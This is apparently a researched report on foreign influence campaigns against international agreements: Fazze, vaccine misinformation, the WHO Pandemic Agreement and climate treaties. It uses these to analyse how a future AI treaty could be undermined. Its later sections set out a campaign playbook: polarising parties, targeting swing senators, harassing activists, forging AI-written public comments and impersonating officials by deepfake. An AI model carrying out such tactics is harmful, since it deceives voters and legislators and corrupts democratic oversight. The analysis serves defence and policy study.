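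The Fazze campaign resembles the case of the paid video-maker who attacks an AI treaty, and its sponsor is also hard to identify. Russia was then selling its own vaccine, Sputnik V, abroad, which is a possible motive, but Facebook declined to speculate about one (Africanews, 2021). The company still banned Fazze under its rules against foreign interference, which did not require proof that a state was involved. Fazze's recruits exposed the scheme. A sponsor who approached fewer people and chose them more carefully might have stayed hidden, and the number of campaigns that have done so is unknown.

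### Reach matters more than falsity

In September 2020, Sahil Loomba and colleagues tested how misinformation affects people's willingness to accept a COVID vaccine. They asked about 4,000 adults each in Britain and the United States whether they would accept one. In each country, 3,000 people then saw five social media posts containing misinformation, while the other 1,000 saw factual posts. Compared with the factual group, the share who would "definitely" accept a vaccine fell by 6.2 percentage points in Britain and 6.4 in the United States.

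Six points would decide a close vote. But the researchers required participants to look at the posts and questioned them again straight afterwards, before the effect could fade or a doctor could answer it. They also measured intentions, not whether people got vaccinated. Other experiments have given mixed results, and *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement by the American Psychological Association, judges the average effect on people's intentions to be small.

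Such experiments don't measure how many people see the material in ordinary life, so a 2024 study by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand combined experiments with data on views. In experiments with 18,725 participants in total, they showed people 130 vaccine headlines and measured the change in their intention to get vaccinated. The best predictor of a drop in that intention was how strongly a headline implied that the vaccine damages health, whether or not the headline was true. They then had other people rate the headlines, and used the ratings and language software to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine links that many Americans saw on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. They multiplied each link's predicted effect per viewer by Facebook's own record of its views.

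The rounded numbers below are based on the view figures in MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024).

| Vaccine links on Facebook, January to March 2021 | Views | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All links | 2.7 billion | 100% |
| Links to sites with low credibility ratings | about 138 million | 5.1% |
| One mainstream headline about a doctor's death | 54.9 million | 2.0% |
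| Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false | about 8 million | 0.3% |

Flagged falsehoods did more harm per viewer than unflagged sceptical content, but few people saw them. Suppose, with invented rates, that a false story dissuades 3 in 100 viewers from vaccination and a suggestive but accurate headline dissuades 1 in 100. With 8 million views, the false stories would dissuade 240,000 people, and with 55 million views, the single headline would dissuade 550,000. Allen and her colleagues estimated that unflagged content encouraging scepticism lowered vaccination intentions 46 times as much as flagged misinformation did. That category is broader than mainstream news, although several of the most damaging links came from mainstream outlets. The most-viewed story was about a doctor who had died two weeks after his injection. The article said the cause was uncertain, but most people who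 scroll past a headline never open the article.

Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* reports the team's estimate that the unflagged content lowered vaccination intentions by about 2.3 percentage points in total. Across some 233 million American Facebook users, that would be more than 5 million changed intentions. The team's rough estimate of people who went unvaccinated as a result is lower, at 3 million, because intentions don't fully translate into behaviour. These totals assume that effects measured in a survey hold up in daily life and add together over many headlines. The gap in views doesn't depend on either assumption. The data cover only links on a single platform, so they miss the memes and unlinked photographs that Fazze's accounts used.

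The three researchers were not studying foreign campaigns, but their result suggests that an operator who wants to reduce support for an agreement would do better to push an alarming, accurate story from a respected newspaper than to invent one. The Chinese contractor behind the comic strips about electricity apparently understood this. However, such a story already has a large audience. A campaign would have needed more than 5 million extra views to increase the readership of the headline about the doctor by a tenth, and the 2026 campaigns about data centres got far fewer. A foreign campaign matters most when it finds a damaging true story that the press has missed, or when a newspaper picks up a story that the campaign has planted.

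### The Pandemic Agreement

The Pandemic Agreement commits countries to prepare for epidemics and to share information and medical products. Member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, began negotiating it in December 2021. It resembles an AI safety agreement more closely than other recent agreements do, because governments would accept burdens now to guard against a shared danger that may come later. From 2022 onwards, its opponents said that it would let the WHO overrule national governments and impose lockdowns or compulsory vaccination.

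The claim is false. The WHO can recommend measures and criticise governments that ignore them, but it can't impose sanctions, as DW explained when users claimed that the UN would send in troops. The final text explicitly states that nothing in it lets the WHO direct national laws or require lockdowns or vaccine mandates. AI negotiators could not copy this denial in full, because an agreement that let foreign inspectors into data centres would transfer some control, and its opponents could exaggerate that fact.

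The people who spread the claim mostly did so in their own names. Christine Anderson, a German member of the European Parliament, warned of "de facto governing power", and the British comedian Russell Brand told his 5.5 million YouTube subscribers that their democracy was finished, according to The Vibes. In Latvia, a member of parliament, Mārcis Jencītis, made the claim, according to the Baltic fact-checking group BECID. PolitiFact traced a video from April 2024 to the Population Research Institute, an American anti-abortion organisation that wanted to defund the WHO. Science Feedback traced an invented story that 194 countries had agreed to arrest opponents of a bird flu vaccine to The People's Voice, a website with a record of fabrications.

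How much of this came from foreign states is unknown, and no published study appears to have measured it. The claim also circulated in Russia, and Russian outlets had strong reasons to repeat it abroad, but the fact-checkers traced their examples to politicians, entertainers and campaigners. A useful estimate would compare how far the claim spread through covert accounts with how far it spread through people like Brand, but nobody has the data on covert accounts.

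American politicians took up the sovereignty argument without needing foreign help. In May 2024 all 49 Republican senators wrote to President Biden opposing the agreement and asking him to submit any such text to the Senate as a treaty, which 34 senators can block. After returning to office in January 2025, Donald Trump ordered the United States out of the WHO and stopped American negotiators from working on the agreement. His quarrel with the WHO was older than the sovereignty argument, however, since he had first started to withdraw in 2020, before the negotiations began.

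Elsewhere the claim did not stop the agreement. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argued that disinformation was harming the talks, and the extra wording on sovereignty may be one result of it. Slovakia, whose prime minister was sceptical of COVID vaccines, forced a committee vote on 19 May 2025, which passed by 124 to 0 with 11 abstentions, including Russia's. The World Health Assembly, in which all member states sit, adopted the text the next day. Posts then appeared saying that countries had "signed" a binding treaty, although adoption only settled the wording. Annie Lab's *Misinformation spreads as WHO member states adopt pandemic agreement* (2025) corrected them.

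Eighteen months later, no government has been able to sign the agreement, because governments must first agree an annex on how countries will share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and what access to vaccines and treatments they will get in return. They missed the original target of May 2026. In September they were still divided over which pathogens to cover, which laboratories and databases should take part and who should oversee the system, though delegates described the mood as calm (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). In November Anne-Claire Amprou, a French diplomat who had helped to lead the negotiations on the main text, joined the leadership of the annex talks (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Governments also reaffirmed that month that they aim to finish the annex by the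 Assembly of May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

This delay comes from a dispute over poorer countries' demand for a guaranteed share of the products that companies develop from samples those countries provide. It has little to do with sovereignty. Sixty countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect, and ratification can't start until the annex is done. The legislatures that the false claim was best suited to frighten have therefore not yet voted on ratification.

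## Campaigns around climate policy

Opponents have fought climate agreements for more than 30 years, both in negotiations and in the US Senate, and some of them were foreign or have been accused of being foreign. Whether a campaign happened is a separate question from whether a foreign state was behind it. In the table, "proved" means that documents, platform data or a police investigation establish the claim. "Only alleged" means that people have made the claim without publishing evidence that settles it.

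| Case | Did it happen? | Was a foreign state behind it? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of climate scientists' emails, 2009 | Proved | Only alleged |
| Internet Research Agency posts on energy, 2015–2017 | Proved | Probable |
| Secret Russian money for opponents of fracking | Only alleged | Only alleged |
| Nord Stream 2's payments to a German climate foundation | Proved | Proved, through a state-controlled company |
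| Fake accounts praising the summit hosts, 2023 and 2024 | Probable | Only alleged |

### The stolen emails

In November 2009, less than three weeks before the Copenhagen climate summit, someone published more than 1,000 emails from the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit, which compiles a widely used record of global temperatures. The emails were genuine. *UK police close 'Climategate' investigation* (Satter, 2012) reports that in some of them researchers had discussed ways to dodge freedom-of-information requests, keep opponents' work out of scientific journals and destroy data. Climate sceptics took the emails as proof that the scientists had manipulated their evidence.

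The Norfolk police closed their investigation in July 2012. They concluded that someone had broken in over the internet in a "sophisticated and carefully orchestrated attack", and Scientific American's *U.K. Police Close Climategate Inquiry* reports that they cleared the university's staff. They named no suspect because the crime crossed borders and they saw no realistic chance of finding one before the three-year limit for bringing charges ran out. *Norfolk Police Inquiry at East Anglia Ends* (2012), a post on the sceptic blog Climate Audit, objected that the police had not explained how they ruled out a leak.

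The evidence that a foreign state stole the files is thin. They first appeared on a server in the Russian city of Tomsk, but a thief anywhere could have put them there. The British government's former chief scientist told The Independent in 2010 that he suspected a foreign intelligence agency. In 2013 an anonymous person sent bloggers the password to the remaining files. The sender wrote that nobody had paid for the theft and claimed to come from neither Britain nor the United States. The message could have come from a lone sceptic or from an intelligence officer posing as one.

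In 2010, a parliamentary committee, a panel of scientists and an independent review under Sir Muir Russell examined the unit's conduct, and none found that the researchers had falsified data. Russell did not doubt their honesty but criticised a consistent lack of openness, so Physics Today's *Investigation of theft of climate research emails ends* (2012) slightly overstated the outcome in reporting that investigations had cleared them of any misbehaviour. Russell published his findings in July 2010, seven months after the summit.

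Surveys by Yale and George Mason universities found that the share of Americans who thought global warming was happening fell from 71 per cent in November 2008 to 57 per cent in January 2010. Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues, who ran the surveys, found that the stolen emails had somewhat reduced trust in scientists, mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualist views. But the Pew Research Center, asking a slightly different question, had already recorded a fall from 71 to 57 per cent between April 2008 and October 2009, a month before the theft. Most of the decline therefore probably had other causes, such as the recession. William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith studied web searches and found that public interest in the affair faded within weeks.

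Saudi Arabia's chief negotiator predicted that the emails would have a huge impact on the Copenhagen talks. But the summit failed to produce a treaty because governments disagreed over how much each would cut, whether the cuts would be legally binding, and whether outsiders could check China's. These disagreements were plain before the emails were released in November. The short accord reached on the final night endorsed the scientific view that warming should stay below 2°C, which governments would be unlikely to have done if the emails had shaken their confidence in the science.

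### Russian posts about pipelines

In March 2018 the Republican staff of the House Science Committee estimated that Internet Research Agency accounts published 9,097 posts about American energy on Twitter, Facebook and Instagram between 2015 and 2017, or about eight a day. Twitter told the committee that more than 4 per cent of the agency's tweets were about energy and the environment, compared with 8 per cent about the American election.

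Many of the posts attacked pipelines, including the Dakota Access oil pipeline, which the Standing Rock Sioux tribe was already fighting in North Dakota. The staff concluded that Russia wanted to disrupt American energy production, which competes with its own. That motive is plausible, but it alone doesn't explain why the accounts also posted on the other side of the argument, as they did on vaccines. A desire to set Americans against one another would explain both kinds of post.

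The Kremlin probably had a part in the Internet Research Agency's work. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2019 that the Russian government supported and directed that work, and Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with Kremlin contracts, admitted in 2023 that he had founded the agency. Much of the intelligence behind the committee's conclusion is still secret.

The House staff measured output but did not try to measure its effect. Oil began to flow through Dakota Access in June 2017 despite the protests. The committee's senior Democrat, Eddie Bernice Johnson, received the report on the morning of its release. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Johnson Response to Majority Staff Report* (2018), she did not dispute that Russia had interfered, but said it had done so "across our society" and gave the 2016 election as her main example.

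### The fracking claim

If fracking for shale gas had spread in Europe, Russia would have lost gas sales, so Moscow had an obvious motive to oppose it. On 19 June 2014 NATO's secretary-general, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, said at Chatham House, a London think tank, that Russia was covertly opposing it. According to Energy Voice, he said he had met allies who could report that Russia "engaged actively" with environmental organisations working against shale gas, and then added, "That is my interpretation".

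Rasmussen named no ally, organisation or payment, and EUobserver's *Nato says Russia funding anti-shale NGOs* noted that he gave no evidence. That headline also went further than his words, because a Russian official can engage with a group without paying it. Natural Gas News' *Environmental Groups React Angrily to NATO Chief's Charges* reported that environmental groups protested in an open letter. Greenpeace had particular reason to be indignant, since Russia had jailed 30 people from a Greenpeace ship the previous autumn after a protest at an Arctic oil platform owned by the state-controlled gas company Gazprom.

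Later attempts to support the claim also produced little evidence. In November 2014 the New York Times reported that officials in Romania and Lithuania suspected Gazprom of stirring up protests against the American company Chevron, but the accusers admitted they had no clear proof. In 2017 Lamar Smith, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, asked the Treasury to investigate whether Russian money had reached American environmental groups through a company in Bermuda. The company denied it, and the Treasury announced no finding.

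Russia's state broadcaster RT openly aired programmes against fracking, and American intelligence agencies judged in January 2017 that these probably reflected Moscow's worries about Gazprom's profits. Nobody has shown that Russia also made secret payments, or that protesters would have stayed at home without them. Even in Poland, where the government welcomed the drillers and most people supported them, ExxonMobil and Chevron left after disappointing results.

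### The pipeline company's climate foundation

Investigators in Germany have documented a payment from a Russian state company to a body that claimed to protect the environment, which those who made similar accusations about fracking could not do. Nord Stream 2 was a pipeline to carry Russian gas under the Baltic Sea to the German state of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern. By 2020, American sanctions threatened companies helping to build it. On 7 January 2021, the state parliament approved a Climate and Environmental Protection Foundation. According to Clean Energy Wire's *Regional leader under pressure over support Nord Stream 2*, the foundation received 20 million euros from Nord Stream 2 AG, which Gazprom wholly owned, and 200,000 euros from the state.

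The foundation paid for tree-planting with schools, but its business arm also bought goods and services to finish the pipeline, in the hope that Washington would not punish a public body. The Irish Times' *Destruction of Nord Stream 2 overshadowed by revelations about dubious means* (2023) put the Russian money at an estimated 165 million euros. The 20 million was public from the start, but the state government was much less open about where the idea had come from.

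A parliamentary inquiry spent four years on that question and on whether the government had been under Russian influence. It heard about 90 witnesses, and the parliament adopted its report of more than 900 pages in July 2026, according to Börse Online. The sharpest conclusions are in *Sondervotum der Abgeordneten Constanze Oehlrich*, a dissenting opinion by the Greens' leader in the parliament. Oehlrich (2026) writes that the idea, the draft charter and the plan for the business arm all came from Nord Stream 2, and that a former minister testified that the climate purpose disguised the real one. Her party opposed the pipeline, but Alliance for Securing Democracy's *German region investigates Gazprom-funded foundation over sanctions’ circumvention* also reports that the company helped draft the charter.

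The inquiry could summon witnesses and obtain government files, but the evidence still had gaps. Oehlrich found no written record of the company's promises to give the foundation a total of 60 million euros. The minister in charge had routinely deleted his emails. A tax official took home documents about the 20-million-euro gift and burned them in her fireplace, according to DW. An investigator without these powers would probably not find a smaller, unannounced payment.

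It is less clear whether the money changed anyone's mind. The state premier, Manuela Schwesig, told the inquiry in December 2025 that her government had backed the pipeline out of conviction, taz reported. State leaders had sought Russian trade for years, and the federal government supported the project too. The company's money gave a willing government the means to finish the pipeline. Schwesig's fellow Social Democrats on the inquiry dismissed it as a party-political show that cost seven million euros.

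Germany halted the pipeline's certification in February 2022, two days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the pipeline never delivered gas commercially. Germany stayed in the Paris climate agreement throughout. The company had used climate protection as cover for an energy project without needing to attack any climate treaty.

### Praise for the summit hosts

The United Arab Emirates, a large oil producer, hosted the 2023 climate summit in Dubai and chose the head of its national oil company, Sultan Al Jaber, to preside over it. That June the Guardian reported that Marc Owen Jones, who studies disinformation in the Middle East, had found at least 100 fake accounts defending the appointment, many with computer-generated faces. The summit's organisers said outsiders had created the accounts to discredit them. The simpler explanation is that someone who wanted to please the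 hosts ran the accounts, though the organisers could be right.

Before the 2024 climate summit in Baku, the campaign group Global Witness found 71 suspicious accounts on X that promoted Azerbaijan as host. In July, most of the top posts under the summit's hashtags criticised the government, but by September the top posts were the organisers' own. In 2020, Facebook had removed thousands of fake pages that it linked to the youth wing of Azerbaijan's ruling party. That makes official involvement in 2024 more plausible, but neither Global Witness nor Jones identified who ran the accounts they found.

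These fake accounts protected reputations and did not argue about the text of an agreement. The Dubai summit, whose president they had defended, ended with a call to move away from fossil fuels, the first in the history of these talks. The most likely harm was to the critics, whose posts became harder to find.

### The Belém declaration

Governments made false information about climate change a subject of the talks at the 2025 climate summit in Belém, Brazil. Twelve countries signed a Declaration on Information Integrity on Climate Change and nine more joined later, according to the Forum on Information and Democracy's *Information integrity at COP30* (2025), though other counts differ slightly. The signatories promised to support reliable news media and to protect scientists and environmental journalists from attacks. The declaration is not binding, and it covers false claims from any source,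 domestic or foreign. All the parties also recognised the problem in the summit's main decision, according to EnviroNews Nigeria.

The funding is modest. Brazil put $1 million into a fund for research and journalism, which received 447 proposals from nearly 100 countries (UNRIC's *COP30 3 Nordic countries pledge to fight false information*). The fund's target is $10 million to $15 million, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *COP30*. At the next summit, in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, the initiative behind the declaration issued guidance on getting credible climate information from AI systems (Global Issues' *COP31*, 2026).

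Several countries made new pledges against disinformation at Antalya, but during the negotiations Saudi Arabia and its allies were trying to weaken the role of science in the texts, according to Fabre's *COP31* (2026). Because they acted openly as governments, a declaration about false information could not address their efforts. The talks ended without agreement on a proposed pact (Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026)).

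### The opposition at home

The foreign efforts look small beside what American companies have spent. The sociologist Robert Brulle added up lobbying reports and found that organisations of all kinds spent more than $2 billion lobbying Congress on climate legislation between 2000 and 2016. Industries that sell or burn fossil fuels outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one.

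In 1989 American oil, coal, car and electricity companies formed the Global Climate Coalition to oppose mandatory cuts in emissions. It told the public that the science was uncertain, although its own technical advisers wrote in 1995 that the basic greenhouse effect "cannot be denied". Some industry lobbyists also worked directly with foreign governments. Donald Pearlman, a Washington lawyer for energy interests, became known for coaching Saudi and Kuwaiti delegates at the climate talks. Opposition like his was both foreign and domestic, because Americans helped foreign states to obstruct an agreement that the American government was negotiating.

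On 25 July 1997, five months before governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican. Under the resolution, the United States should not sign any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that required cuts from rich countries without commitments from developing countries in the same period. Even senators who wanted a climate treaty voted for it. The resolution was not binding, but it showed negotiators what could pass the Senate. Kyoto exempted China and India from cuts, and President Bill Clinton signed it in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate.

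That September, after the vote, an industry campaign began spending $13 million on advertisements against the treaty, about as much as the Belém fund hopes to raise for the whole world. The White House campaigned for the treaty. Both had far more reach than any covert network investigators have found. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the debate and found that overall opinion barely moved, but that strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved further apart. This split was a greater danger to the treaty than the small change in overall opinion, because the treaty needed votes from both parties.

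George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001. In notes for a meeting with the Global Climate Coalition that June, State Department officials wrote that he had done so "in part, based on input from you". Officials have an incentive to flatter such visitors, but no comparable document credits a foreign covert campaign with turning an American president against a climate agreement.

Covert foreign campaigns could therefore have added little to American opposition to the Kyoto Protocol, since the whole Senate already shared it and 34 votes would have been enough to block the treaty. The open positions of foreign governments mattered much more. The Senate's main objection was that China and other developing countries would accept no limits on their emissions, and those countries said so themselves in the negotiations. Donald Trump made a similar complaint about China in 2017 when he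 announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, which Barack Obama had joined without a Senate vote.

A campaign could have a different effect where opinion is evenly balanced, but climate policy offers no clean test of this. The closest case is the House of Representatives' climate bill, which passed by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009, five months before the email theft, and died in the Senate without a vote. Senators who opposed the bill cited the emails, but its sponsors were already struggling to win enough senators from coal and oil states to reach 60 votes during a recession.

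## How support for AI restrictions could be worn down

The US Senate opposed the Kyoto Protocol's terms before any foreign campaign could have made a difference. AI restrictions start from a stronger position, because majorities in both American parties supported them in 2026 polls. But few voters rank AI among their main concerns, and voters disagree about cooperating with other countries. A foreign campaign might therefore block an agreement without turning most Americans against AI restrictions.

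### What Americans tell pollsters

Two thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI and 12 per cent want less, according to *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026), published in October by a progressive polling project. Most also want AI development to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too quickly in a September poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. In a Quinnipiac University poll the same month, which offered four options, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

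Support for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, depends on the question. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 per cent of 1,000 registered voters surveyed in September opposed companies building it. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that 82 per cent of likely voters agreed in June that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. The higher figure is less reliable because people tend to agree with statements pollsters put to them, and because the institute has a sister organisation that campaigns for AI regulation.

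The institute also had voters choose between policies. A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's beat no regulation by 63 to 17 per cent, but lost to mandatory safety standards by 66 to 21. Many people apparently accept a ban because they dislike having no rules. Opponents of a strict treaty could exploit this by offering a mild domestic law as the alternative.

Voters are less united about working with other countries. In a Fox News poll in May, 51 per cent of registered voters said the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation rather than act independently (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Neither this question nor a similar one from the AI Policy Institute mentioned a binding treaty, let alone one with China, so the results are only a rough guide to how voters would react to such a treaty.

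| What people favoured or agreed with (2026) | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More regulation of AI (October, Navigator Research) | 66% | 74% | 61% |
| AI is developing too quickly (September, Labow) | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it (June, AI Policy Institute) | 82% | 84% | 83% |
| Coordinating with allies on standards (June, AI Policy Institute) | 55% | 55% | 49% |
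| Coordinating with other countries instead of acting independently (May, Balara) | 51% | about 60% | about 40% |

AI is rising quickly as a political issue, but from a low base. Navigator Research asked people to choose five issues for the president and Congress to focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 21 per cent in October 2026. Inflation and the cost of living reached 61 per cent.

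Voters also have no settled view of which party handles AI better. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more, 21 per cent the Republicans and 39 per cent neither. The Republicans had a small edge in a New York Times and Siena poll (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*).

Democrats and Republicans may already be moving apart. In a poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of five points. An AP-NORC poll in September found a gap of 22 points. Between the two polls, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown and President Trump opposed one, so some Republicans may have followed the president. But the pollsters used different wording and samples, and only asking the same question repeatedly could show whether the gap is growing.

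### How China and jobs change the answers

The largest shift comes from an older survey, published no later than 2024, by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group. The group asked people whether they preferred policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, then asked again after they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. The share who wanted the fastest development rose from 19 to 33 per cent. The first answer may also have influenced the second, since people could guess what the pollster had in mind.

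Even so, two thirds of them did not choose maximum speed, and newer polls that mention China have had similar results. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority of voters preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead. A Fox News poll in December 2025 found that eight in ten preferred careful development to speeding up to stay ahead. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults think it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half think competing with China is that important. All these questions concern restraint within the United States. An agreement that also slowed China should lose less support when pollsters mention China, if voters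 believe China would comply.

The effect of mentioning jobs is less clear, because pollsters rarely ask the same question both with and without a reference to jobs. Navigator Research found that 35 per cent of Americans put economic damage, such as job losses, among their two greatest worries about AI, while 36 per cent put economic gains, such as new jobs, among their two greatest hopes. A campaign could therefore tell workers that a treaty would protect their jobs or that it would send those jobs to China, and some people would be ready to believe each claim.

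### Changing the average opinion

The most obvious way to attack an AI agreement is to persuade the public to oppose it. A campaign would test arguments on small groups, spread the most persuasive one through many online accounts and paid speakers, and wait for opinion to shift in the polls that legislators read.

To reduce support for more regulation from 66 per cent to 50, a foreign influence campaign would have to change the minds of about one American adult in six, or more than 40 million people. Even the vaccine-sceptical stories on Facebook, which had a far larger audience than any known covert campaign, lowered vaccination intentions by only about two points. The next section examines whether AI-enabled persuasion could have a larger effect.

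Public approval of the Iran nuclear deal fell by 12 points in about two months in 2015, so a fall on nearly this scale has a precedent. But Israel's open campaign against the deal was only one cause, and the deal still went ahead.

### Making the treaty a party issue

A campaign could try to turn one party against the treaty rather than shift average opinion. Its operators would pose as members of each party and link the treaty to the politicians the other party dislikes most. They would then amplify the angriest replies until politicians felt pressure to take a side. Once party leaders took sides, many voters would follow without further prompting from the campaign.

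The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen demonstrated this last step in experiments published in 2003. He showed American students a generous or a strict welfare plan and told some of them which party supported it. Liberal students backed the strict plan when they believed Democrats did, and conservative students backed the generous one when they believed Republicans did. Most denied that the party's position had influenced them.

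The Internet Research Agency tried something similar in Houston in May 2016. One of its Facebook pages invited Texans to a protest against an Islamic centre, and another invited Muslims and their supporters to the same street at the same time. People came to both protests. The Senate Intelligence Committee's chairman said the advertisements had cost about $200. But Americans already disagreed about Islam and immigration, so the operators only had to bring two hostile groups together. On AI, they would have to create the hostility themselves unless American politicians had already done so.

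### How four senators could stop a treaty

Suppose a treaty limiting AI training in the United States and China has 70 likely votes in the Senate, 47 from the president's party and 23 from the opposition. All 100 senators will vote, so it needs 67. A foreign campaign targets four of the 23 opposition supporters, each from a different state and facing a difficult primary election, in which the party's own voters choose its candidate.

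The campaign's accounts pose as local opposition voters and describe the treaty as the president's plan to let foreign inspectors into American companies. Support for the treaty among opposition voters in the four states falls from 60 to 40 per cent. If opposition voters make up half of each state's voters and nobody else changes their mind, support in each state falls by 10 points. The four senators switch, and the treaty fails with 66 votes for and 34 against.

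A 10-point fall in support in four states would barely show up in a national poll. If each state had 1 per cent of the country's voters, national support would fall by 0.4 points. Even if the states were as large as Ohio, Georgia, North Carolina and Michigan, which together have about 13 per cent of the population, it would fall by only 1.3 points. National polls commonly have a margin of error of about three points.

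The example assumes a 20-point shift among a party's voters, which no covert foreign campaign is known to have achieved. The campaign would also have to get the four senators to vote against the treaty, because if they stayed away, the treaty would need only 64 of the 96 votes and would pass with 66. However, a senator who fears a primary challenge may switch after a few hundred angry calls, long before opinion has moved that far.

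Treaties can pass the Senate by narrow margins. In December 2010 the Senate approved New START, an arms-control treaty with Russia, by 71 votes to 26, with thirteen Republicans in favor. Because treaties need a two-thirds majority, seven switched votes would have defeated it.

Supporters of a treaty would have to track opinion in individual states to notice such a campaign in time. This is affordable. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* reports a February 2026 survey of 3,969 likely voters across eight states, or about 500 in each. A second poll of that size would probably detect a 10-point fall in support in a state.

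### Discouraging the people who care most

Since few voters rank AI as a priority, most of the pressure on Congress for restrictions probably comes from a small number of activists, scientists and donors. A foreign campaign could try to make them give up. It would identify the leaders, collect whatever might embarrass them, and harass them while posing as their supporters. It would also try to convince them that the cause is hopeless and that their fellow leaders are corrupt. The public could go on supporting restrictions in polls even after the letters and donations stopped.

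Russian operators used some of these tactics against the Women's March, the American protest movement that brought millions onto the streets in January 2017. The New York Times reported in 2022 that 152 Russian accounts had posted about Linda Sarsour, a Palestinian American who was one of the march's four leaders. A research group counted 2,642 of their tweets about her, many accusing her of extremism. Sarsour faced threats, and the movement later split.

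How much the Russian accounts contributed to the split is uncertain, because the leaders also had a real dispute over antisemitism. Some of them had ties to Louis Farrakhan, a preacher known for antisemitic speeches. The campaign for AI restrictions also has internal disagreements that a foreign operator could inflame, such as whether to demand a ban or accept safety standards.

### Faking public opinion

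Legislators and officials often judge public opinion by the messages they receive, and a campaign can forge these messages. It would obtain names and addresses from marketing lists or stolen data, write messages in those people's names, send them in bulk, and have friendly politicians cite the total.

Americans faked public comments in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. The agency received more than 22 million comments, and in 2021 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

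There were fake comments on both sides. Broadband companies paid $4.2 million for a campaign in favour of repeal, in which contractors were supposed to recruit real supporters with rewards such as gift cards. Several contractors copied names from old lists instead, and the campaign produced more than 8.5 million fake comments and half a million fake letters to Congress. James found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. A 19-year-old student submitted more than 7.7 million comments against repeal under invented names.

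Because of the fake comments, officials could no longer use the public comments to learn what people thought. Ryan Singel, a researcher at Stanford, had to filter out duplicates and form letters to find about 800,000 unique comments, of which 99.7 per cent opposed repeal. The fake comments did not decide the outcome, as the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, had opposed the rule for years, and the commission repealed it by three votes to two. About half a million comments came from Russian email addresses, but anyone can register such an address, and investigators have not shown that the Russian state was involved.

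Duplicate messages exposed much of the fraud, but AI can now make every message different. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell tested AI-written messages in 2020 by sending about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the rest. Legislators answered 17.3 per cent of the students' emails and 15.4 per cent of GPT-3's. A reply shows that an office took the sender for a constituent, but not that the message affected a vote.

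### Reaching officials and experts

A campaign may work without any public messaging if it recruits one well-placed person, such as a committee chairman who can delay a hearing or a scientist whose doubts about inspections would be taken seriously. Its operators look for someone with debts, ambitions or a grievance, offer money or access, and ask for a favour that the person can defend as an honest opinion.

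Robert Menendez of New Jersey was the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which handles treaties. In July 2024 a jury convicted him of taking bribes, including gold bars, and of conspiring to act as an agent of Egypt. Prosecutors showed that he had secretly drafted a letter in which Egyptian officials asked other senators to stop blocking $300 million in military aid.

AI lets operators impersonate real people when they approach officials. In September 2024 Senator Ben Cardin, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Ukraine's former foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba. The caller asked politically loaded questions, such as whether Cardin supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin grew suspicious and ended the call. The authorities have not publicly identified the caller. A similar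 call could draw an American negotiator into a damaging remark about an AI treaty, which the operator could release just before the vote.

Few people know enough to judge whether inspectors could detect a secret AI training run, so discrediting or recruiting a handful of them could distort the debate. But governments need these experts to talk to foreign colleagues, as Zeng Yi and Xue Lan did on Senator Sanders's panel.

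### Persuading each public that the other side will cheat

A campaign could also attack people's belief that the other country will keep its word, without challenging the treaty's aims. In the United States, it would present an ambiguous satellite picture of a Chinese building as a hidden data centre. In China, it would spread an American official's careless remark as proof of a secret project. Each government would deny the charge and demand more inspections of the other, and both publics would take this as confirmation. Russia used some of these tactics in its attacks on chemical weapons inspectors.

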